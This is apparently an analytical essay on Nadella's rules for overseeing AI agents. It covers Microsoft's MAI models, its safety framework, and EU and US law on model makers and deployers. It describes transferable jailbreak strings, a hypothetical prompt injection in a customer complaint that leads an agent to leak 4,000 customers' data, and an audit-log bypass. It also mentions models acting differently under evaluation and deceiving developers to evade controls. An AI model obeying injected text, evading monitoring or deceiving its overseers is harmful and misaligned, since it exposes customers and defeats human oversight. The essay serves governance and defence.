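The researchers also had models grade one another, which is closer to the check Nadella has in mind. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company, which supports Nadella's ban on self-checking. But graders from other companies still scored models too highly.

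These percentages measure how often two models choose the *same* wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas the r in the formula measures whether they go wrong on the same cases. The refund check has only two outcomes, pay or refuse, so two models that are both wrong always agree, whatever r is. The models in the study are also old by now, and answering exam questions is not much like spotting a dishonest customer. The study is good reason to doubt that r is zero, but the retailer can't get the value of r from it.

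The retailer or its software firm could estimate r from past cases. Suppose they run both models on 2,000 claims known to be fraudulent. Each model misses 100, or 5%, and both miss the same 30, or 1.5%. Rearranging the formula gives r = (0.015 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.26. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 shared misses, and they would need to repeat it after each major change of model.

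Deliberate attacks could raise the correlation well above anything in past records, because an attacker can keep looking for wording that fools both models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated strings of text that broke the safeguards of open-weight models, then tried them on commercial models whose weights they could not access. Many of the strings also worked on the commercial models, though far less often on Claude. A second model is therefore worth having against attackers, but it does not replace a limit in the payment system.

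### More suppliers, more to check

Each extra supplier also adds work for administrators. Microsoft's European customers have had one setting for Claude across Copilot, another for Claude in Office applications such as Word and Excel, and a third for Claude models with data retention. According to Microsoft, the Office setting was on by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026, while the Copilot-wide one was still off. A new customer's staff could therefore have been using Claude in Excel while its administrator believed Claude was disabled. Microsoft is retiring the Office setting on 9 December, which will help. Customers who build agents in Copilot Studio have further controls in a different administration site.

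Besides adding Anthropic's models, Microsoft has documentation for connecting Copilot to models from Mistral, a French company. It also publishes a list of the subprocessors that may handle customer data, and customers can subscribe to changes in the list. Someone at the deploying company has to read the notices, compare the terms and work out which of the company's files may go to which supplier.

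The amount of testing needed grows faster than the number of models. If three models take turns doing the work and checking each other's, there are six combinations of worker and checker, and a new version of any one model changes four of them. With two models there are only two combinations, but a new version of either model changes both. A small firm might get more safety from one thoroughly tested model, with strict limits on what it can do, than from three it has barely tested. The firm could keep a second model for outages and otherwise use it to check only large payments.

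### The commercial case for diversity

Nadella had made the economic case for using several models in his June essay. He compared the concentration of value in a few models with the early years of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while national output looked healthy. He argued that a company should build its own learning loop on top of the models it rents, so that its employees' knowledge and its AI systems improve together. The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella warns AI will hollow industries* highlights his test of "sovereignty", which is whether a company can change its frontier model without losing what it has taught the system.

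The same preparations would also help with much of what Nadella argued for in October. A company that owns its tests, its records and the rules for what an agent may do can move them to another model, and can use them to judge a new model, investigate a bad refund or keep working after the old model is shut down. Nadella can recommend all of this for both commercial and safety reasons.

The two arguments lead to different choices of second model. For bargaining power, a buyer should ideally choose a close substitute that does the same work in the same way, so that switching is cheap and the first supplier knows it. A good checker should differ from the first model, at least in its mistakes, and running it alongside the first adds to the cost. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that the market supplies substitutes more readily than checkers.

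They also differ on Microsoft's own position. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* takes the June essay's argument seriously but adds that Nadella was protecting Microsoft's role as the "control plane", the layer from which a company manages its models and data. He was fairly open about that ambition, describing Microsoft in his June interview with Stratechery as "a trusted purveyor of a platform" on which others create value.

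A common control layer is safer in some ways, because one set of permissions and logs is easier to get right than three. But if every model signs in through Microsoft's identity service and runs in Microsoft's containers, a fault in either can expose all the models at once, and switching from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's would not reduce that risk. Nadella's sovereignty test concerns the model, but a company could also apply it to its cloud supplier by checking whether it could move its permissions, records and tests to Amazon or Google.

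## Microsoft's own MAI models

Microsoft has to judge another company's safety assurances when Copilot runs on a GPT or Claude model, as any deployer does. With its own MAI models, it writes the assurances, hosts the model, builds the product and sells the customer the controls. MAI is therefore a good test of whether a company that both supplies a model and has authority over it can keep those roles separate.

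### The family and its purpose

Mustafa Suleyman's team announced seven models on 2 June 2026. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, reasons in written steps before it answers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, and reports a score of 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks. Microsoft therefore had a good medium-sized model in June, but not a frontier one. Suleyman (2026) also wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that he expected the computing power behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold within three years.

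Microsoft soon began using the MAI models in its own products. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to MAI. Bing Image Creator uses an MAI image model, and *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) linked the new MAI Code 2 to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

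MAI Code 2 was one of seven more models that Microsoft released on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that it reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft is competing mostly on price, with models that come close to the frontier in some kinds of work.

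A larger model may follow. In October Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider, says Suleyman told staff that the model outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the computing power. Almost no customer could repeat this comparison, which Suleyman said Microsoft had made confidentially, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models.

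Suleyman calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) defines as advanced AI "designed to serve people and organizations, not to replace them". Nadella, by contrast, tells companies to presume that a model is compromised. The two positions are compatible, since a company can try to build a trustworthy model and still contain it. But a statement of purpose is only a vague assurance. A code of conduct could be more useful if it is specific enough for a deployer to test the model against it. In September 2026 Suleyman's team opened a public consultation on a code of conduct with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

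In the same month, Suleyman called for coordination among rival AI companies. This would be relevant to the problem of MAI if it led rivals to test one another's models, because Anthropic's staff have no reason to rate a Microsoft model too favorably. But rivals that coordinate could also agree on standards that all of them can easily meet.

### Nadella's principles applied to MAI

Two Microsoft documents contain most of the relevant commitments. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), last revised in February, is the company's safety framework for its most capable models. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers the company's wider practice in the year to June. The table compares both documents, and the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, with Nadella's seven principles.

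| Principle | What Microsoft has published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without imitating other companies' models | Whether the model's mistakes differ from theirs |
| Observe everything | Its platforms log agents' actions and the enforcement of permissions | Whether customers' logs hold all that Microsoft's do |
| Verifiability | It screens frontier models at several stages and at least every six months | How a model behaves with a customer's own tools |
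| Independent controls | Its identity, permission and container products also work with other companies' models | Whether a customer can get by without Microsoft's controls |
| Independent auditability | Internal auditors, the board and invited outsiders examine its work | Whether an outsider can inspect records uninvited |
| Containment | It sells containers for agents and lists loss of control as a danger | What level of that danger would stop a release |
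| Incident disclosure | It promises reports to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate" | What Microsoft considers appropriate |

The first row is more promising than it may look, because MAI-Thinking-1 might check a Claude agent better than a model trained on Claude's answers would. Many developers train models partly on other models' output, which is one plausible reason why models share mistakes. Microsoft kept AI-generated text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining as far as it could, and the model learned to reason without seeing another model's reasoning. A trial on the retailer's past refund claims would show whether it is the better checker.

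An incident with Copilot is relevant to the second row, although Microsoft does not link it to an MAI model. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft had captured the activity in a separate internal system. It searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log. The incident supports integration, because only a company with records from several layers could have reconstructed what happened. But customers reading their own logs would have seen nothing wrong, and they had to accept Microsoft's conclusion that nobody had exploited the gap.

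Microsoft's security centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated over 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft sorts those cases by type. Disclosed information accounted for 21.3% and "AI-derived harm" for 13%. A deployer choosing between an MAI model and a Claude model would also need to know which model each case involved and which control failed.

Microsoft also has different internal rules for its own products and other companies'. This year it added a "Deployer Chapter" to its Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook for its staff. The chapter requires teams to assess an application before they use it, plan for incidents and make sure someone can halt it. These requirements are close to what Nadella asks of every deployer, but they apply only to third-party applications. When Microsoft's human resources department uses Copilot, the requirements for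 developers apply instead. Microsoft's reason is that it knows more about how its own products were built, and it describes taking similar precautions with them, such as having advisers review Copilot's draft replies to employees. Still, the chapter would require a deploying team to check for itself whether the developer's claims hold in its own work, which a team can easily neglect to do when the developer is a colleague.

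### What triggers a review and who can block a release

Under the framework, staff first test a model on general abilities such as planning and software engineering. A model with frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment for five dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with serious cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft may release a model only if its safeguards bring the risk down to low or medium. The company also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

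Microsoft commits to the first test for any model that falls under the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act, which depend largely on how much computation went into training. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

MAI-Thinking-1's base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), which took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 may therefore fall below the threshold, unless its later training added more than 40% to the total. MAI-Base-2 would exceed it, at about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, if Microsoft trained it on the same amount of text. Microsoft may well have tested MAI-Thinking-1 regardless of the threshold, since it also writes of assessing its "most advanced" models. Its wider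 Responsible AI Standard covers smaller models too.

The executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They receive a written case that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not name these officers or require that a delegate have no stake in the launch. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings and has members from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. A committee of the board hears from the company's responsible AI leaders.

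Many people can therefore object to an MAI model, but everyone with the power to block one answers to Microsoft. GPT-4, by contrast, needed approval from a joint board with OpenAI. Microsoft once supported a coordinated global licensing regime, which would have put decisions about frontier models generally in outside hands, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

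Microsoft added loss of control to the framework in February, defining it as a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, which is when an emergency brake would matter. The company has published definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk for cyberattacks and autonomy but not for loss of control, and writes that it is still researching how to test for this danger and how much risk to accept. The transparency report describes the revision as an update "to address loss of control risks", which might lead readers to expect more than the framework contains. Few companies have a good test for loss of control, as Anthropic's failure to foresee its own incidents showed, and Microsoft acknowledges the gap in the framework itself. But an officer asked to approve MAI-Base-2 for use in agents would have no published standard for loss of control to apply.

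A model rates "high" for autonomy if it can complete a range of general tasks that would each take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. MAI Code 2 may be close to that level if it codes almost as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft has promised to publish each model's risk classification, so a deployer considering MAI Code 2 should look for its autonomy rating.

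### What outsiders have tested

Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to independent red teaming, in which independent experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, before releasing any highly capable new model it trained. The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 has a section on independent red teaming, so Microsoft appears to have kept the promise for that model. Microsoft first offered the model privately to selected customers and opened a public preview in August.

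Last year Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that test for general risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. It has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The totals cover all of Microsoft's AI products and don't show how much access any of these testers had to a particular MAI model. The framework allows outsiders to test a model directly or only to review Microsoft's internal tests. Internal experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders.

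Microsoft's transparency report gives more detail on testing its two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, than on testing its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. For MAI-Image-1, staff tested the raw model, added filters, attacked it with internal and public test sets, and then tightened the rules on pictures of children even though this blocked some harmless images. For MAI-Image-2, they also reviewed more than 2,000 pictures by hand. MAI-Thinking-1 gets a single paragraph, which names harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns but gives no results. The model's technical report fills some of that gap. A retailer would care more about the reasoning model, which could be used to issue refunds.

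### How banks check their own models

Banks have long had to employ both the people who build a model and the people who check it. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the statistical models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans and estimating losses. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. Validators examine the design, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The regulators wrote that this works only if validators have the right incentives, competence and influence. They also expected banks to validate models bought from vendors, an earlier version of Nadella's rule.

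In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model review group approved a flawed new model for estimating how much the bank's investment office could lose in a day, even though staff ran it by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. One formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which made the office's trades look safer than they were. The trades lost about $6.2 billion that year. The error helped hide the risk but did not cause the losses. JPMorgan's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the investment office and might have been more willing to overlook flaws.

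Internal separation can therefore work, but the people checking a model need protection from the people waiting for it. Microsoft provides some of this protection through independent experts, internal auditors and rules against retaliation. The framework would be stronger if it also required that whoever approves a release have no sales target or bonus tied to that release. It also gives no outsider a right comparable to bank supervisors' power to demand validators' files and order changes, though some AI laws are beginning to do so.

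Validation is also harder for an AI model. A bank can compare yesterday's estimate with today's loss, but an agent's failures are too rare for a daily check. Suleyman's "hill-climbing machine" is a development process in which staff measure each change and keep what improves the scores. The process includes safety tests, which should make the models safer in the respects that the tests measure. But if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, passing becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe in other respects. Validators therefore need tests that the developers have never seen. Microsoft's own researchers have found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so these tests should also resemble ordinary work.

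### One company or several

Microsoft's best argument for integration is that it can act at every layer. In the framework, it describes placing safeguards in the infrastructure, the model and the finished system together. If the refund agent ran on an MAI model, Microsoft could notice a fault, switch the model off, correct it and test the new version itself, whereas it would have to wait for OpenAI to retrain a GPT model. Microsoft's image teams already share findings between the Azure platform and Bing. The retailer would also have fewer companies to deal with after a failure.

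The objection is that Microsoft would gain from a favourable answer at each of those steps. It earns money if customers trust the model, saves money if Copilot's automatic mode chooses MAI over a more expensive Claude model, and sells the tools that customers use to check the result. These incentives could bias its judgment without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may find its failures easier to explain away, and a deadline was enough to make the JPMorgan reviewers do so. When Copilot uses Claude, Anthropic publishes a system card, METR reviews some of Anthropic's claims and Microsoft can run its own tests, so one of them may notice another's mistake. With MAI, the customer has Microsoft's account and whatever the invited testers were able to see.

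Integration probably makes it easier to repair a known fault but harder to discover one that Microsoft has missed or would prefer to treat as minor. A retailer that chose an MAI agent could compensate by keeping a copy of its refund records outside Microsoft's systems and having another company's model check large payments, though it would lose some of the simplicity of buying everything from one supplier.

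## What the law requires of model makers and deployers

If Microsoft sells a refund agent that runs on an MAI model, the EU's AI Act treats it as the "provider" of both the model and the finished system. If the same agent runs on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model and Microsoft is the provider of the system. A retailer that uses the agent is a deployer in both cases. The Act sets separate duties for each role, whereas the newest US state laws place nearly all duties on the model maker. Bank regulators, by contrast, hold a bank responsible for whatever it buys. Nadella's rule therefore matches some existing laws and contradicts others.

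The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI were due to begin, and postponed those duties by at least 16 months.

### What model makers owe the firms that build on them

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to supply information to firms that plan to build those models into their own systems. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires documents that give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the size of input it can take and the kind of data it was trained on.

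Test results are not on that list. They belong in a second file, which the maker keeps and hands over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The software firm behind the retailer's agent could reasonably argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without seeing its test results, but the Act also lets the maker protect its trade secrets.

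The retailer is not entitled to either file, because model makers owe the duty to firms that build AI systems, and the retailer only uses one. A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is mostly exempt from the requirements for both files unless the model poses systemic risk.

Makers of systemic-risk models must also test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the weights from theft. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine model makers since 2 August 2026.

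The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) anticipated Nadella's main idea by 15 months. Its glossary defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, and also by AI models and AI systems. But the definition covers only threats to the model maker's own secrets, such as a model copying its own weights out of storage, and not threats to a retailer from an AI agent in its payment system.

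A company that adapts a model to its own data rarely takes on these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that firms that modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, which is far more than any retailer will use.

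### Who has to build the brake, and who has to use it

Most of the deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone should get credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. A bank's loan-scoring agent falls under Annex III, but an agent that handles furniture complaints falls under neither annex.

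Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The 2026 amendments did not change that article. *Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Together, the two articles make the provider responsible for building Nadella's emergency brake and the deployer responsible for assigning someone who can use it.

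The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, before anyone else. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer whose logs are stored on the software firm's servers may therefore have no logs that it is required to keep, and it should ask for a copy in its contract.

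Nadella's principle of independent controls goes further than the Act, which requires deployers to use and monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers may set their own limits, but one that carefully follows poor instructions has met much of its duty.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to firms that build on a model | Model maker | August 2025 |
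| Test systemic-risk models and report serious incidents | Model maker | August 2025 |
| Build a way to stop a high-risk system | Provider of the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Oversee and monitor it, keep logs, suspend use | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Help a firm that takes over as provider | The previous provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and the later one, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether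 putting a newer model into an otherwise unchanged agent counts as a significant change. Builders replace models every few months, so the answer could determine how long existing agents stay exempt.

The EU has also softened a duty that covers deployers of every kind of AI. They used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any level of it. Legislators understandably wanted to spare small firms a burden, but an employee who doesn't understand an agent is a poor choice to be responsible for stopping it.

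### How a deployer becomes a provider

If the retailer lets its complaints agent decide which customers may pay for a table in instalments, the agent is judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's text, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way replaces the software firm as the provider of that particular system. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The retailer would have to document the system, have its compliance assessed and make sure that people can stop it, even though it has never examined the model's internals.

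The 2026 amendments require the previous provider to give the new one more help by supplying adequate documentation, explaining "known limitations and failure modes" and allowing access for testing. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and access it will give. The original text covered suppliers of tools and components but did not name models. Regulators will be able to fine companies that breach either duty up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

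But the previous provider has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A software firm can do that with one sentence in its standard terms, and has every reason to. The retailer would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needs to perform them. That is fair if a company ignores a plain prohibition, but if every supplier routinely adds the sentence, the new right to information will be of little use.

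The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from the written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may not know who is building a credit-scoring system on it, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no category for a host that only runs someone else's model, though such a host may count as the supplier of a service. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the Act's roles.

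The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the model, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities supervise most other systems, and also the outside companies that deploy them. Read literally, these rules put Microsoft's Copilot under the AI Office when it runs on an MAI model and under a national authority when it runs on Claude. Copilot's automatic mode could switch between the two models, and so change the supervisor, within hours.

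### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

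New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

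A company that only buys access to a model has no duties under these laws. It can read the published frameworks, though, and California must give the public a way to report critical incidents. But California's definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously hurting more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face might meet that last part of the definition, but the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly would not.

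Colorado's 2024 law would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide on jobs, loans or housing, and to assess each system's impact every year. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. Deployers will still have to tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable decision and offer a human review. Developers will have to give deployers documentation.

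The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law to override them. The order singled out Colorado's law. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's registration suggests that the state expects to enforce its law on schedule. If Congress overrode the state laws, model makers would have fewer legal duties, and most deployers would notice no change.

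### What banks owe for their vendors' products

US bank regulators have applied something like Nadella's rule for years. In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance under which a bank that hands work to a vendor is as responsible for operating safely and legally as if its own staff did the work. The regulators expect a bank to examine the vendor beforehand, negotiate rights to information and audits, monitor the vendor's performance and plan how to end the arrangement. A vendor's assurance is only one piece of evidence. The regulators expect more checking when a bank depends more heavily on the service.

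Their guidance on models is less settled. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on validating models with a revised version that excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are changing so fast. A bank that buys a refund agent must still manage the vendor under the 2023 guidance, but no current model guidance covers the agent. Examiners can rely on the general requirement to run a bank safely, and a cautious bank would probably keep applying the old principles.

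But US bank regulators can also examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. Certain service providers must warn a bank as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts its services for four hours or more. The bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about the worst incidents.

The EU does much the same under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes financial firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors also named 19 technology suppliers as critical, including Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, and put them under direct oversight. Nadella's essay likewise makes the user of the technology responsible, but it doesn't include direct oversight of the supplier.

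### One leak and who hears of it

Suppose the retailer has 300 employees and sells throughout the EU. Its software firm gets an OpenAI model through Azure. On a Friday evening, someone hides an instruction in a complaint. The agent looks up 4,000 customers and emails their names, addresses and orders to an outside account. At nine on Monday, after several customers have reported strange calls, the retailer's staff work out what happened.

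The clearest duties come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates these agents.

| Who | Must tell | By when | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its data protection authority | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Yes, because the leak puts customers at risk |
| Retailer | The 4,000 customers | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
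| Software firm | Retailer | Without undue delay | Yes, as soon as it knows |
| Retailer | Software firm and AI Act authorities | Immediately | No, because the agent is not high-risk |
| OpenAI | AI Office | Within 15 days at most | Only if OpenAI hears of the leak and it counts as a serious incident |
| Anyone | Other companies with the same agent | No deadline | No such duty |

The retailer has until nine on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. It must describe the kind of breach, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences and its response. The strange calls suggest that the risk to customers is high, so it should write to them too. In the United States, the retailer might not have to notify anyone of the same leak, because most state breach laws protect names only in combination with something like a social security or bank account number. California's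 SB 53 would not cover the leak either.

OpenAI's duty to report is uncertain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code of practice requires a model maker to report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The maker then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A breach of data protection law can count as a serious incident, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. But the code's four specified systemic risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and an incident involving 4,000 furniture orders is far from any of these.

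OpenAI may never face the question. The software firm bought the model through Microsoft, which promised customers in its documentation that OpenAI would not see their prompts. The code requires makers to give downstream companies and users a way to report incidents, but it does not require the retailer to use one.

More of the rules would apply if the agent also approved instalments, but they would still not cover the model maker. From December 2027 the retailer or the software firm, whichever was the provider, would have to investigate and report a serious incident. *Article 73* in the European Commission's text allows 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The report goes to the national authority, which informs the Commission. OpenAI would hear of the incident only if its contract required the provider to tell it, or if an investigator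 asked it for information. The reporting article has applied since August 2026, but it covers almost nothing for now because it is limited to high-risk systems and the rules that define those have not started to apply.

Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could obscure the cause of an incident. The rule is sensible, but an engineer hurrying to repair an agent could easily break it.

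Several useful facts about the furniture leak would probably never leave the two companies that know them:

- the wording of the hidden instruction, which might work on every other customer of the software firm
- the permission that let an agent meant for single orders look up 4,000 people
- the harness instructions in force that Friday, which the software firm may have changed since
- whether Microsoft's or OpenAI's filters examined the complaint and let it through
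- earlier attempts that failed

The data protection authority could ask for some of this, because the GDPR requires the retailer to keep a record of the breach. But an official with hundreds of notifications to read will seldom ask which version of a harness was running.

Part of the trouble is that the leak is both a security breach and an AI failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it notes that the two kinds of incident can be related. In the retailer's case, an outsider could compromise the agent only because the model obeyed text it should have treated as a customer's complaint. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked for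 comments on how reports under the AI Act should fit with those under other regimes.

### Disclosing which controls failed

European law already requires the prompt notice to affected people that Nadella asks for when personal data is involved. He also wants the industry to learn which controls failed. The closest legal requirement is that model makers send reports to the AI Office, but other deployers don't receive them. Nadella would also want the harness instructions disclosed, but the law lets the software firm keep them to itself.

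Companies have decent reasons for keeping quiet. A published attack helps attackers until everyone has repaired the weakness, and an admission that a control failed may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation addresses this problem with confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. A similar body for AI agents could circulate the hidden instruction to software firms within days without naming the retailer. Nadella's essay calls for "mechanisms" of this kind but doesn't propose one.

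Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

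Microsoft's signature matters because it publicly commits the company to part of what its chief executive had asked of others a month earlier. If the alerts work, OpenAI might warn Anthropic about an attack that affects both their models. A retailer or a small software firm is not among the companies sharing alerts, although it is the one that would have to change a setting. If "serious" means roughly what it means in California, a leak from a furniture shop would never produce an alert.

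### Which way the duties are moving

In 2026 lawmakers mostly added to the duties of model makers and postponed or reduced those of deployers. That summer, the European Commission gained the power to fine model makers, and the EU postponed its rules for deployers. New York and Illinois chose to regulate large developers, and Colorado dropped the broadest deployer duties in the United States before they took effect.

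One of the EU's new prohibitions directly contradicts his rule. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The European Parliament and Council add that a deployer that makes such images by accident does not break the ban, even if the provider left out safeguards it should have built. The deployer may rely on the provider to have built them, but other laws still apply to the deployer, and it may still have obligations to the victim.

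Data protection and banking law support Nadella's rule better. A retailer that chooses to give an agent access to customers' records must protect those records, and a bank is responsible for its vendor's mistakes. These duties don't depend on an AI statute. Both bodies of law also place duties on suppliers, so they don't support a version of his rule that makes only the deployer responsible.

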